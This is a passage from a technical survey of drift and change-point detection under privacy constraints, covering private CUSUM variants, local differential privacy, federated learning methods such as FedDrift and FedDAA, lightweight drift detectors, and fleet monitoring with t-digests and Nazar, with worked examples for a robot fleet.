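| Each outcome by randomized response | One outcome | 14 |
| Each robot's count, with noise | A robot's whole day | 590 |

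With an epsilon of 1, the delay ranges from eight hours to more than a year and a half, depending on who adds the noise and whether the privacy guarantee covers a single task or a whole day.

### Private detectors, 2018 to 2026

*Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2018) gave the first private methods for detecting a change between two known distributions. Its online detector runs on a trusted server and uses a sliding window of recent data. For every possible change time in the window, it adds up the log-likelihood ratios since then, as CUSUM does, and takes the largest sum. At each step, it adds fresh Laplace noise to the largest sum and compares the result with a threshold to which it added noise once, at the start. After an alarm, a second procedure adds noise to the sum for each possible change time and reports the time with the largest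 noisy sum. The detector and the second procedure each use half of the privacy budget, the total epsilon that the operator allows.

The amount of noise depends on A, the most that swapping one observation can change the log-likelihood ratio. For the robots, a failure adds 0.405 and a success subtracts 0.0103, so A is 0.416. The noise has a scale of 8A/ε on the statistic and 4A/ε on the threshold.

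The paper measures how accurately the method dates the change, not how quickly it raises an alarm. For data already collected, the error bound is the larger of two terms, one for chance variation and one for the added noise. The noise term is proportional to 1/ε and does not grow with the length of the record. For the robots, at ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the noise term is about 4,900 tasks, or half a day's work for the fleet.

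In simulations with 200 observations and a change at the midpoint, accuracy fell as epsilon decreased from 1 to 0.1, but the method still worked when the real change was larger than the one it assumed. Online detection was harder. A window of 200 was too short, so the online simulations used 700 and included only a large change, such as a rise in a yes-or-no rate from 20% to 80%. With normally distributed data, false alarms were still frequent at epsilons of 0.5 and 1. Each observation after a rise from 20% to 80% provides about 375 times as much evidence as one after the robots' rise from 2% to 3%, so these simulations show little about how well the method detects faint drift.

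An operator rarely knows the distribution after a change. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the likelihood ratio with the Mann-Whitney statistic. For each possible change time, this statistic compares every earlier observation with every later one and records how often the earlier one is larger. One observation can affect only a small share of these comparisons, so the statistic needs little added noise to protect privacy. The error that privacy adds to the estimated change time grows roughly as ε^(−1.01), almost the same rate as when the distributions are known.

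They tested the method on 200 seconds of stock prices from October 9, 2012, which contained a visible drop. The ordinary, non-private statistic placed the drop at second 92. Compared with that estimate, 1,000 private runs at each of three epsilons from 0.1 to 1 lost little accuracy. Simulations with normal data used shifts of one and five standard deviations and epsilons up to 5. Some of these values were larger than in the 2018 paper because the problem is harder when the distributions are unknown.

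The online version tests for a change only at the middle of its window, so it can't detect one until half a window of new data has arrived. It also can detect a change only if values before it are typically larger, or typically smaller, than those after it. The method therefore suits a continuous reading such as motor current better than a record of successes and failures, in which most comparisons are ties.

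Berrett and Yu were the first to study the problem under local privacy. In their simplest case, each unit adds Laplace noise to its reading, and the server looks for a change in the mean. For ε up to 1, the detection delay grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the delay. They proved that no locally private method can avoid this growth, even if each unit adapts its noise to what others have already sent.

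They mainly study changes in the relation between several input features and an outcome, which is close to concept shift. Here too, local privacy makes small changes harder to find. The detection delay grows as 1/κ^(2+d) without privacy and as 1/κ^(2+2d) with local privacy, where κ is the size of the change and d is the number of features. With five features, a change half as large therefore takes 128 times as long to detect without privacy and 4,096 times as long with local privacy. A fleet using local privacy should therefore monitor only a few well-chosen numbers per robot. They also simulated 10,000 observations of a single feature, with a change halfway through and epsilons from 1 to 6, and the false-alarm probability stayed below the 10% limit throughout.

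None of this work on central privacy gave formulas for the two quantities an operator cares about most, the average run length and the detection delay. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, derived bounds on both for a private version of CUSUM. It keeps Page's recursion and adds Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε to the running sum at each step and once to the threshold, where Δ is the quantity called A above. For an average run length of γ, the delay is at most about

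log γ / (h · I), with h = min(ε/2Δ, 1),

where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as before. Ordinary CUSUM has a delay of log γ / I. If epsilon is at least 2Δ, the two agree in the limit of rare false alarms. Below that, the bound grows as 1/ε. Nobody has yet proved whether another method could do better there.

For the robots, 2Δ is 0.83, so an epsilon of 1 leaves the bound unchanged in this limit. An epsilon of 0.1 multiplies the bound by 8.3, and protecting a robot's whole day of data at an epsilon of 1 multiplies it by 16.6. One false alarm a year, or one in 3.65 million tasks, is still some way from the limit. At that rate, ordinary CUSUM uses a threshold of 15.1, while the private version's guarantee requires 25.0. An operator who sets the threshold by simulation should need a smaller increase.

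Xie and Zhang simulated shifts in the mean of Laplace-distributed data, with 10,000 runs per setting. For a shift of 0.2, where 2Δ is 0.8, the delay was close to that of ordinary CUSUM at epsilons of 0.8 and 1 and grew at smaller ones. For a shift of 0.5, the corresponding epsilon was 2. A larger change is easier to detect but requires more noise, because each observation can have more weight in the sum. With normal data, a single observation can have unlimited weight, so they had to let the privacy guarantee fail with a probability of up to 10%, which is high for sensitive records.

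Xie and Zhang's detector was also much faster than the 2018 one at every epsilon they tried. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which uses half its privacy budget to estimate when the change happened. Xie and Zhang also swap the older method's two noise scales when they describe it, putting the larger one on the threshold.

In *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of dating a change in data already collected, under local privacy and with known distributions. They showed that the privacy penalty is of order 1/tanh²(ε/2), which is 4.7 at ε = 1 and about 4/ε² when ε is small. This is the first of the two factors in the 44-fold penalty above. The second depends on the distributions, and the theory represents it by a constant.

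They studied two ways to randomize data that can take many values. The first groups values with the same likelihood ratio and applies randomized response to the groups. The second reduces each value to a single bit, showing whether it fits the old or the new distribution better, and randomizes that bit. In simulations with 2,000 counts whose mean rose from about 1 to about 4, the single-bit method estimated the time of the change more accurately under strong privacy, and the grouping method was more accurate under weak privacy. For a robot's success-or-failure record, both methods reduce to plain randomized response.

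The paper also improves the bounds for the ordinary, non-private method. For the robots, the 2018 bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimated date is within about 490,000 tasks of the true one. The new bound reduces this to 7,100 tasks, or 17 hours of the fleet's work. When outcomes are sent by randomized response at an epsilon of 1, the new bound is about 280,000 tasks, or 28 days. An operator could still use a date this accurate to identify the software release that came before a decline, provided releases are months apart.

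### Repeated releases and the privacy budget

Each release of information about the same data weakens privacy. Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons add up, so two releases at an epsilon of 1 together have an epsilon of 2, which is a weaker guarantee. A detector that checks the data every minute would seem to exhaust any privacy budget within hours.

The detectors for a trusted server avoid this because they publish nothing until the alarm, so a single budget covers any number of noisy comparisons up to that point. In exchange, they need a wider margin around the threshold, which in the 2018 analysis grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the operator also shows the running sum on a dashboard, each update is a further release, which this budget does not cover.

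The guarantee also covers only one entry in the stream, but a robot contributes thousands. Suppose the server publishes a noisy failure count every day at an epsilon of 1. The epsilon for each task stays at 1 because the task appears in only one count, but a robot appears in every count, so after a year the epsilon for its whole record is 365, which gives practically no protection.

To protect a robot's whole month at a total epsilon of 1, the server could publish 30 daily counts at an epsilon of 1/30 each. A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% would add 3,000 failures over the month, but the noise in the 30 counts would have a total standard deviation of about 4,600. A single count published at the end of the month would have a standard deviation of about 850, so the rise would be 3.5 standard deviations. Publishing less often makes the fleet's statistics more accurate, but the operator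 may learn of a problem a month late.

Local noise has another weakness when a robot's readings are similar from day to day. Each reading gets fresh noise, so averaging many reports cancels most of the noise and exposes the robot's typical value. Berrett and Yu assume that readings are independent over time. They call the dependent case an open problem and say it is unclear even how to define a valid privacy mechanism for it.

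### Hiding units and finding the faulty ones

If a privacy guarantee covers a robot's whole record, no release can reliably identify that robot as faulty. Suppose the server publishes a list of suspect robots at an epsilon of 1, and a healthy robot has a 0.1% probability of appearing on it. The guarantee limits a faulty robot's probability of appearing to 2.7 times that, or 0.27%, whatever its record contains. An operator who wants to repair individual robots has to let someone see individual records, or leave the test to the robot and its owner.

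Secure aggregation causes a milder form of the same problem. It gives the server only the fleet total, which is slow to show a change in a few robots (116 days when 25 of the 500 change). The statistics that avoid most of this delay, such as the sum of local CUSUMs and the mixture, need a separate number from each robot, which secure aggregation is designed to withhold.

As a compromise, the server could receive totals for smaller groups, such as one for each site, gripper batch or software version, with a minimum group size. Anthropic's Clio, which summarizes conversations with a language model, uses such a minimum for its clusters. If the 25 changed robots form one group, its total shows the change in about six days, but if they are spread evenly over all the groups, the totals help very little.

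Noise slows detection much more in small groups than in large ones, because the amount of noise does not depend on the group's size. For a group of 25 robots, noise that protects one outcome at an epsilon of 1 raises the detection time only from 6.4 days to 7.5. Noise that protects a robot's whole day raises the variance of the group's daily count 83-fold, and detection takes about 480 days. For the full fleet, the same noise raises the variance fivefold.

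With anonymous reporting, the server keeps every measurement but cannot follow any one sensor over time. As Sun and colleagues explain, this rules out methods that run a CUSUM for each sensor and combine the results. In their model, the server knows how many sensors of each type there are and how each type behaves before and after the change, but the measurements arrive in no particular order. Their mixture CUSUM calculates the probability of the data after the change under each possible assignment of measurements to types, then adds up these probabilities. It divides the total by the same sum calculated for before the change. The logarithm of this ratio replaces the usual log-likelihood ratio.

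They proved that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay in this setting. But the rule becomes hard to compute as the number of sensors grows. Ten sensors of two equally common types can be assigned in 252 ways, and 100 sensors in about 10²⁹ ways, so the paper also offers an approximation that takes the same amount of computation for any number of sensors. Both versions are designed to detect a change across the network and can't identify which sensor a technician should replace.

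Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García propose a way to find units whose data differ from the rest without collecting the data. Their method applies to federated learning, in which each unit trains a shared model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting weights. The server compares the weights of each pair of units, dividing the size of the difference by the average size of the two sets of weights. A unit whose weights differ greatly from the others' may have worn equipment, wrong labels or a malicious owner, and the server can exclude it or group it with similar units.

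The raw data stay where they are, but the server has to see each unit's weights separately and before any noise is added. It therefore has to be trusted, since the paper lists reconstructing training data from intercepted weights as a known attack. Secure aggregation would remove this risk but make the comparison impossible.

The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. The test used 50,000 synthetic cancer records, divided by country into ten simulated hospital networks, with a model trained on each. No network differed significantly from the rest, so there was no drift to detect. The paper also sets the amount of noise for the later training without calculating the epsilon it provides. It leaves that calculation, and the case of servers that cannot be trusted, to future work.

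Another way to ease the conflict is to hide something other than the unit. Lau and Tay (2020), in *Quickest Change Detection with Privacy Constraint*, distinguish data privacy, which keeps raw measurements from the fusion center, from inference privacy, which prevents an observer from deducing a particular sensitive fact. In one example, a sensor turns on the air conditioning when someone enters a room, but its readings can also reveal how many people are there and what they are doing. In another, a wearable device should detect when its owner becomes active and may recognize walking, but should not reveal typing.

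Lau and Tay's method randomly maps each reading to one of a limited set of symbols. The mapping should make the sensitive activities look alike while keeping them distinct from the resting state. The delay is again log γ divided by the evidence per observation, now measured on the symbols, so the best mapping keeps as much of that evidence as the privacy limit allows. Finding the best mapping is a hard optimization problem, which they solve only approximately. They also extend the method to networks in which each sensor has its own mapping.

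This protection is narrower than differential privacy, since the designer must list the possible states in advance and choose which to hide. Lau and Tay argue that differential privacy is too strict for some uses, because it assumes an adversary who already knows every record except one. The narrower goal suits a fleet because a home robot could report under its own name that its gripper is slipping, while the mapping hides what the household was doing at the time.

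## Federated learning and clients that drift at different times, 2022 to 2026

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay where they were produced. Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. A server sends the current model to some of the units, which this field calls clients. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them into the next version. The aim is to minimize

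F(w) = Σₖ pₖFₖ(w),

where w is the model's weights, Fₖ(w) is the model's average loss on client k's data, and pₖ is usually client k's share of all the data. The loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Classical versions of the method assume that each client's data keep the same distribution over time.

The term "client drift" is misleading here because it usually refers to a side effect of training. Between rounds of averaging, each client's copy of the model adjusts to that client's data, so the copies move apart even if no client's data change. *STORMGUIDE-FL* (2026) distinguishes this from concept drift within a client, which is what a fleet monitor has to detect, and notes that most research treats the two separately.

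Drift is hard to detect with a single test for the whole fleet, because clients differ from the start. A robot in a dim warehouse has always had darker images than one in a bright warehouse, so a test that compares the two will find a difference even if nothing has changed. Clients also change at different times and in different directions. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of traffic cameras at different intersections, where weather and lighting don't change at the same time. It calls this asynchronous drift, and other papers call it staggered drift.

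### A higher failure rate with no worse robots

Suppose an operator has 900 robots at easy sites, which fail at 1% of their tasks, and 100 at difficult sites, which fail at 5%. The fleet's failure rate is 1.4%. If the operator then adds 300 robots at the difficult sites, and these also fail at 5%, mix shift alone raises the fleet's rate to 2.2%.

More data does not help. If each of the 1,300 robots does 20 tasks on their first day together, about 580 tasks fail, compared with the 364 expected at the old rate. The gap is 11 standard deviations, so almost any test of the pooled rate would raise an alarm that day.

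A mix shift can also hide a real decline in performance. Suppose the operator instead adds 1,000 robots at easy sites while a bad update raises the failure rate of the original 900 from 1% to 1.4%. The fleet's failure rate falls from 1.4% to 1.38%, even though those 900 robots fail 40% more often than before.

To compare each robot with its own past, the operator subtracts the number of failures expected from its record from the number it had today, then adds up these differences across the fleet. Robots with a steady 5% failure rate then contribute nothing on average. If each robot's expected number is estimated from 100 days of past work, the estimation error adds 1% to the variance of a one-day test but doubles the variance of a 100-day test. A new robot has no record, so the operator has to use the records of similar robots.

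The operator can also stratify, which means calculating a separate failure rate for each type of site. With 900 robots at easy sites and 400 at difficult ones, the fleet should fail at 2.2% if neither type has changed, and this matches the observed rate. Reweighting leads to the same conclusion. It keeps the old mix of 90% easy sites and 10% difficult ones, and the adjusted rate remains 1.4%. Both methods correct only for differences that the operator has recorded. If one site starts to get heavier parcels and nobody records weight, its failure rate rises and its robots seem to have become worse.

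### FedDrift and one model for each concept

In *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) found that a worldwide average hid a local change in satellite images from five regions. The task was to classify buildings and land use. The mix of classes changed slowly worldwide but much faster in Africa, where the share of single-unit homes grew and the share of places of worship fell. After a large change in 2014, a model trained on all regions correctly classified 48% of the African images and 66% of the others.

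The FedDrift method groups clients by concept, meaning the relation between inputs and labels, and keeps a separate model for each concept instead of one model for all clients.

At each time step, every client tests all the existing models on its new data. If the lowest loss has risen by more than a threshold δ since the previous step, no existing model fits the new data, so the client starts a model of its own. Otherwise it joins the group whose model fits best.

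For example, suppose δ is 0.04 and a client's best loss was 0.10 yesterday. Today the two existing models have losses of 0.45 and 0.40, so the client starts a third model. A week later the same change reaches another client. The first two models also have high losses there, but the third has a loss of 0.12, only 0.02 above that client's previous best. The client joins the third model without raising an alarm and benefits from its training on the first client's data.

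If several clients start new models at once, the server can't determine whether their data reflect the same new concept, different ones, or none. FedDrift therefore keeps the models separate at first and may merge them later. For each pair of models, the server measures how much worse each performs on the other's data than on its own. The larger of the two increases is the distance between the models, and if it is below a threshold δ, the server averages them into one. The server repeats this check at every step, because two new models of the same concept may look different until they have trained enough.

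FedDrift-Eager, a simpler version of FedDrift, puts all newly drifted clients into a single group. This works if only one new concept appears at a time. If two appear together, the group trains one model on contradictory data.

The main drawback is the amount of communication, since every client has to receive every model. Jothimurugesan and colleagues also acknowledge a privacy risk, because a new model may contain what a single client learned from its own data.

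Other designs keep one shared model. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), drift at a single client starts a training round for every client. The clients that have not drifted take part so that the shared model doesn't shift too far toward the drifted client's new data. *DriftGuard* argues that retraining every device takes too many resources when only some have drifted. False alarms would trigger even more retraining, and they become more frequent as the fleet grows.

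### How close FedDrift comes to an oracle

Jothimurugesan and colleagues compared FedDrift with an oracle, an ideal version that is given the concept each client's training data come from. All the tests except the one on satellite images used ten simulated clients over ten time steps, with 500 new samples per client at each step. In SINE, a curve separates two classes of points, and the drift swaps the classes. In CIRCLE, the boundary is a circle that moves and grows. In SEA, the drift shifts a cutoff on the sum of two measurements. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the drift swaps the labels of two digits. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, and the number after each dataset's name is its number of concepts.

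| Test | No adaptation | Best earlier method tested | FedDrift | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINE-2 | 52.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| CIRCLE-2 | 88.4 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| SEA-2 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| MNIST-2 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SEA-4 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| MNIST-4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Satellite images | 58.6 | 59.4 | 64.8 | unknown |

FedDrift helps most in MNIST-4, where clients move to different new concepts at the same time. It has no advantage in SEA-2, where the two concepts are so similar that a single model does about as well. The satellite images have no oracle because nobody knows their true concepts.

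In one MNIST-4 run, FedDrift merged the extra models that clients had started after detecting drift. Six clients drifted at the third time step. Five detected it and started new models, while the sixth kept the old one. FedDrift created seven models in all, but from the fifth step on, merging had reduced them to four, one for each concept. Merging can also undo false alarms. With δ lowered to 0.01 on SINE-2, three clients raised false alarms at the same step, and their models merged back into the original within two steps.

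The table leaves out the steps at which a drift has just happened, because no client has had a chance to adapt. Including them lowers FedDrift to 85.4% on MNIST-4, still close to the oracle's 85.8% and above the best earlier method's 81.6%. A further test used a label shift, which does not require separate models. Clients moved from one pair of digits to another, and the digits kept their correct labels. Including the drift steps in this test lowered FedDrift from 99.6% to 70.7%, about the same as the oracle, and reversed its ranking against a method with one shared model, which scored 89.4%. The shared model had already learned the new digits from other clients, whereas FedDrift's specialized models had not been trained on them.

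The local alarm is the crudest part of FedDrift because its threshold ignores how many samples a client has. If the robots with 20 tasks a day applied the same rule to their daily failure rates, with δ at 0.04, each would raise an alarm whenever it had more failures than the day before. This is because one extra failure raises the daily rate by five percentage points. A healthy robot with a 2% failure rate would raise a false alarm on 24% of days, so a fleet of 500 would have about 119 false alarms a day.

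Jothimurugesan and colleagues recommend a more rigorous test for real use. They report each method's results at its best-performing threshold, which an operator could not know in advance, but using a fixed threshold of 0.04 changed FedDrift's accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

### Separating new rules from new inputs

*FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) is designed to avoid treating every shift as a new concept. If the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, old data are harmful and a client should discard them. If only the inputs or the label frequencies have changed, the old data are still correct, and discarding them makes the model forget useful cases.

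Each client summarizes its data in a prototype, a table of the model's average output on the samples with each label. These averages shift when the meanings of the labels change, but stay roughly the same when only the label frequencies change. The server clusters the clients' current prototypes and sends the cluster centers back. Each client then finds the center closest to its previous prototype and the one closest to its current prototype. If the two centers differ, the client treats the labels' meanings as changed and trains only on its new data. Otherwise it trains on both old and new data.

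Peng and Tang tested FedDAA on standard image collections with 60 clients over six time steps. They simulated all three kinds of drift by changing labels (concept drift), rotating images, and varying how common each label was. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, FedDAA averaged 66.0% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for FedDrift and 66.6% for an oracle. The difference between FedDAA and FedDrift was larger on older data. At the last step, FedDAA correctly classified 65.6% of unrotated images labeled by the original rule, compared with 36.7% for FedDrift. Removing the drift detector lowered FedDAA's average from 66.0% to 62.5%, so the detector helps, but Peng and Tang don't report how often it was right.

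FedDAA's design also has gaps that this experiment could not reveal. The cluster centers describe only the clients' current data. If the right answers changed in the same way for every client at once, no center would represent the old rule, and a client's old and new prototypes could easily fall in the same cluster. FedDAA might then miss a change that a simple test of the fleet's error rate would catch. The server also always uses at least two clusters, so it would have to split a uniform fleet arbitrarily. A client near the boundary could then switch clusters by chance and discard good data.

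Drift in the inputs alone is easier to test for across a fleet, because histograms can be added together. For example, each robot counts how many of its images fall into each of ten brightness ranges, and the server adds up the counts and compares the totals with those from a reference period. This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The server needs only the totals, so the test works with secure aggregation.

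Repeating the test for each feature shows which ones have changed, but not necessarily why. A dirty lens can alter brightness, contrast and sharpness together, and the feature that changes most may not be the cause. A mix shift also affects histograms. If the 300 new robots work in dim warehouses, the fleet's images become darker on average even though no camera or building has changed, so here too the server should compare each site with its own past.

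### Detecting drift on small devices

*Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning* (Forsman and Jakobson, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, adapted FedDrift's approach to devices with little memory. Forsman and Jakobson intended the method for heavy trucks and worked with an adviser from Volvo Group. FedDrift is poorly suited to a truck's computer because it makes every client test every model at each time step and needs large batches of stored data.

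In one federated learning method, a client learns from one sample at a time while a small program tracks its errors. When the program raises an alarm, the client discards its model and trains a new one on recent samples. The client downloads the other groups' models only after an alarm, once its new model's error rate has settled, and tests them on its latest data. If the best of those models does about as well as its own, the client joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.

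They tested nine detectors with 9 to 15 simulated clients on three Raspberry Pi computers. Three of the detectors illustrate the trade-offs:

- DDM keeps a running average of the error rate since the start. It raises an alarm when the average is about three standard deviations above its lowest point.
- HDDM-A divides the record into an older and a recent part and compares their error rates.
- MDDM-A looks only at the last 25 results and gives the newest ones more weight.

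The table shows how many changes each detector found, followed by its false alarms and its mean delay in samples.

| Simulated change | Number of changes | DDM | HDDM-A | MDDM-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden swap of classes, simple boundary | 15 | 15 found, 9 false, 22 | 15 found, 0 false, 8 | 15 found, 0 false, 12 |
| Sudden swap, complex boundary | 45 | 43 found, 0 false, 90 | 44 found, 2 false, 21 | 45 found, 0 false, 12 |
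| Gradual swap | 45 | 45 found, 1 false, 160 | 45 found, 1 false, 102 | 45 found, 0 false, 92 |
| Moving circle | 45 | 13 found, 17 false, 1,190 | 0 found, 0 false | 1 found, 0 false, 289 |
| Mixture of four concepts | 55 | 50 found, 6 false, 159 | 55 found, 1 false, 19 | 55 found, 36 false, 10 |

Swapping the two classes makes a good model wrong almost every time, so the change is very easy to detect. The moving circle is a more realistic test because the old and new boundaries overlap. Five of the nine detectors found none of the circle's 45 changes, and two found one each.

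Short windows explain part of this. If a client's error rate rises from 2% to 8%, the average number of errors in 25 results rises from 0.5 to 2, but even at 2%, chance often produces two. FHDDM, another of the nine, uses a limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance. With 25 results and the thesis's more sensitive setting, accuracy has to fall about 37 percentage points below its best before FHDDM raises an alarm. No such detector on a single robot could pick up a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

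DDM also reacts slowly, even though it has no window. It averages errors over the client's whole record, so after a long period with few errors, new ones take longer to move the average. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum resets to zero whenever it would go negative.

In the mixture of four concepts, missed changes did more harm than false alarms. A client that raises a false alarm retrains and usually returns to its old group, which wastes computation but leaves the group's model intact. MDDM-A had 36 false alarms and ended with four groups, one for each concept. DDM had six false alarms but missed five changes, and it ended with seven groups, several of which switched concepts. In one case, a client moved to a new concept but stayed in a group with one other client, and the accuracy of their shared model fell from 87% to 57%.

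With the moving circle, the misses may have done more harm than the scores show. The shared model never scored below 90%, even without a detector, but the thesis scores a model at each moment on the concept it fits best. Clients with a different concept may have had many more errors.

### False alarms and delay

Researchers mostly judge methods for staggered drift by their accuracy after adapting, which is a weak measure of how reliably and promptly they detect drift. A method can score well despite many false alarms if merging undoes their effects, or despite late alarms if the score excludes the transition. Neither Jothimurugesan and colleagues nor Peng and Tang report a false-alarm rate or a detection delay. Gholizade and colleagues find no consensus on how to evaluate long-term accuracy, forgetting, stability and resource use together. Studies of drift detectors outside federated learning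 often provide more information about alarms. Singh, for example, also measured the number of days until the first detection.

Even a reported delay can mislead, because it may leave out the drifts a detector missed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that its own measure of delay covers only detected drifts. In an extreme case from the Chalmers thesis, a detector called FHDDMS had a mean delay of just 51 samples on the moving circle but found only one of 45 changes.

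The thesis reports false alarms only as totals for each experiment, which an operator cannot use directly as an average run length. Its simulated changes are also far more frequent than most real ones. In the mixture experiment, nine clients went through 55 changes in about three minutes. If a real robot goes through two changes a year, nearly all of its data come from periods with no change, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

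These methods also miss much of the statistical benefit of having a fleet. FedDrift and the thesis pool data to train models, but each client uses only its own errors to decide whether it has drifted. A robot would still need months to detect a rise in its error rate from 2% to 3%, however many others had the same problem. The operator can pool data from the affected robots once their alarms have identified them, but a small change may never trigger those alarms.

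*Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) presents a test for attacks that suddenly change some clients' data, and reports both false positives and the time of the alarm. In the simulation, five of ten clients changed halfway through 500 time steps. When no clients changed, the test raised a false alarm in 4.6% of runs. It detected a shift of 0.5 in the clients' parameters in only 17% of runs, a shift of 1 in 97%, and larger shifts in every run. The alarm came an average of 162 steps after the change for a shift of 1, and 85 steps after it for a shift of 3. The test also estimates when the change happened, and for a shift of 1 the average estimate was only 15 steps late.

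## Phones, cameras and routers running the same model, 2023 to 2026

Federated learning is less common than central training, in which an operator trains the model in a data center and sends copies to phones, cameras or routers. The operator then learns little about how well the copies work, because users rarely label their photos or payments. The copies can also perform differently from the start. Phones have different cameras and microphones, and compressing a model to fit a small device can lower its accuracy on some classes.

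These devices still produce evidence that an operator can pool. Every device can send summaries of its inputs and report when its model's confidence is low. A larger model can also check a device's answers, but the operator may have the resources to check only a few.

### Summaries that a server can merge

Karayanni, Shahla and Hsiao (2024), in *Distributed Monitoring for Data Distribution Shifts in Edge-ML Fraud Detection*, designed a monitor for payment apps that detect fraud on the phone. Each phone keeps a compressed summary of its payments. The server merges the summaries into one distribution for the fleet and compares it with the training data using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 50% of training payments were below $20 and 46% of current payments are, the statistic is at least 0.04.

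The summary is a t-digest, which replaces individual values with centroids. Each centroid stores the average and count of a cluster of neighboring values. To merge two digests, the server pools their centroids and combines neighbors, weighting each average by its count. For example, a centroid of 30 payments averaging $10 and one of 10 payments averaging $12 become a centroid of 40 payments averaging $10.50. Adding up the counts from the lowest centroid to the highest gives the fleet's cumulative distribution.

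Unlike a histogram, a t-digest needs no bins agreed in advance, because it places its centroids to suit the data. But each phone's centroids sit at different values, so the server can't simply add them up by secure aggregation.

A phone sends its digest after a set number of payments, with metadata such as the user's age and location. The metadata lets the server keep a digest for each of several groups, which helps distinguish a real change from a mix shift. In an example with four groups, a message from a 65-year-old man in New York updates three of the group digests. When a group's digest covers enough payments, the server runs the test and then empties the digest.

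Karayanni and colleagues measured how much the compression distorts the test. From 284,807 real credit card transactions made in 2013, they drew 100,000 as training data and another 100,000 as new data. They raised the amounts in the new data at random, by different degrees, and repeated each comparison 15 times. The median difference between the compressed and the exact statistic stayed below 0.004, and below 0.002 when the data had shifted. They also used two synthetic collections, with more than 8 million transactions between them, in which some users suddenly changed their spending, as many people did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. With 500,000 transactions per test, the errors were even smaller.

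Such errors hardly matter at the alarm thresholds of 0.03 to 0.05 that the paper describes as standard. But a fixed threshold does not account for sample size, a weakness it shares with the population stability index. Compared with 100,000 training payments, a group of only 2,100 new payments would exceed 0.03 by chance in about 5% of tests. With 100,000 new payments, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is only about 0.006, so the operator could look for much smaller shifts. The compression error starts to matter at that level, because the largest error on nearly unshifted data was just under 0.006.

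The share of the fleet that changes also limits how far the statistic can rise. If 2% of payments come from users whose behavior has changed, the statistic can rise by at most 0.02, however drastic the change. Karayanni and colleagues acknowledge that the test can therefore barely detect new kinds of fraud, since almost all payments are legitimate. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a complete change in how thieves behave moves the statistic by at most 0.001, which is less than the compression error.

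Digests save more bandwidth on devices that produce more data. A digest takes up about as much memory as 1,000 raw payments, and in the server tests each phone collected 20,000 payments before sending a digest. Someone who makes five payments a day would need 11 years to reach that number. A phone that reported monthly would have about 150 payments, and compressing so few saves little. The design suits a router or an industrial sensor better, because these produce thousands of readings a day. On the server, processing five million payments in raw batches took 1.5 times as long as merging digests.

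Karayanni and colleagues leave a formal privacy guarantee and a sliding window to future work. Without a sliding window, the monitor discards all evidence after each test, a weakness it shares with Shewhart's control chart. If a change begins halfway through a batch, the older payments in that batch also dilute it.

### Nazar and the log of uncertain answers

An operator cannot tell from a shift in the inputs whether the model has become worse, or why. In *Nazar*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore start from the model's confidence and look for what the uncertain cases have in common. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the system, also called Nazar, at ASPLOS, a computer systems conference.

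In the 2023 version, the phone raises a drift flag whenever the model's top prediction has a probability below 0.9. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probability. Hao and colleagues compared eight detection methods and rejected those that needed examples of drifted data, a second model or an extra backward pass through the network. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on batches of confidence scores was slightly more accurate than this threshold for batches of more than four images, but they chose the threshold because a phone may take a long time to fill a batch.

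A single flag is weak evidence that an image is distorted, and the flags become useful only when the server can compare many of them. Hao and colleagues tested the flags on a set of images, half of them clean and half with one of 16 artificial distortions, such as blur or fog. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of distorted images that are flagged. The best score was 0.73, but flagging every image would have scored 0.67.

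For each image, the phone sends the flag to a central drift log, along with metadata such as the time, the device and its location. The server can add further details, such as the weather at that location. Hao and colleagues explain the analysis with a log of five images from an app that identifies animals:

| Phone | Location | Weather | Drift flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helsinki | clear | no |
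| B | New York | clear | no |
| B | New York | clear | yes (a false alarm) |
| B | New York | snow | yes |
| A | Helsinki | snow | yes |

The cause is snow, which makes the images look different from the clear-day photos in the training data. Nazar finds it with frequent itemset mining, which here searches the table for attributes, or combinations of up to three, that often occur with a flag. Both snow images have flags, compared with one of the three others, so snow has a risk ratio of 3, meaning that a flag is three times as likely in snow. The risk ratio for New York is 1.33, because two of three images there have flags, compared with one of two in Helsinki.

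By default, a candidate cause must have a risk ratio of at least 1.1, at least 51% of its images must be flagged, and those flagged images must make up at least 1% of the log. Snow, New York, phone B and several combinations, such as snow in New York, all pass. A person could see that most of these are redundant, but Nazar is meant to run without supervision.

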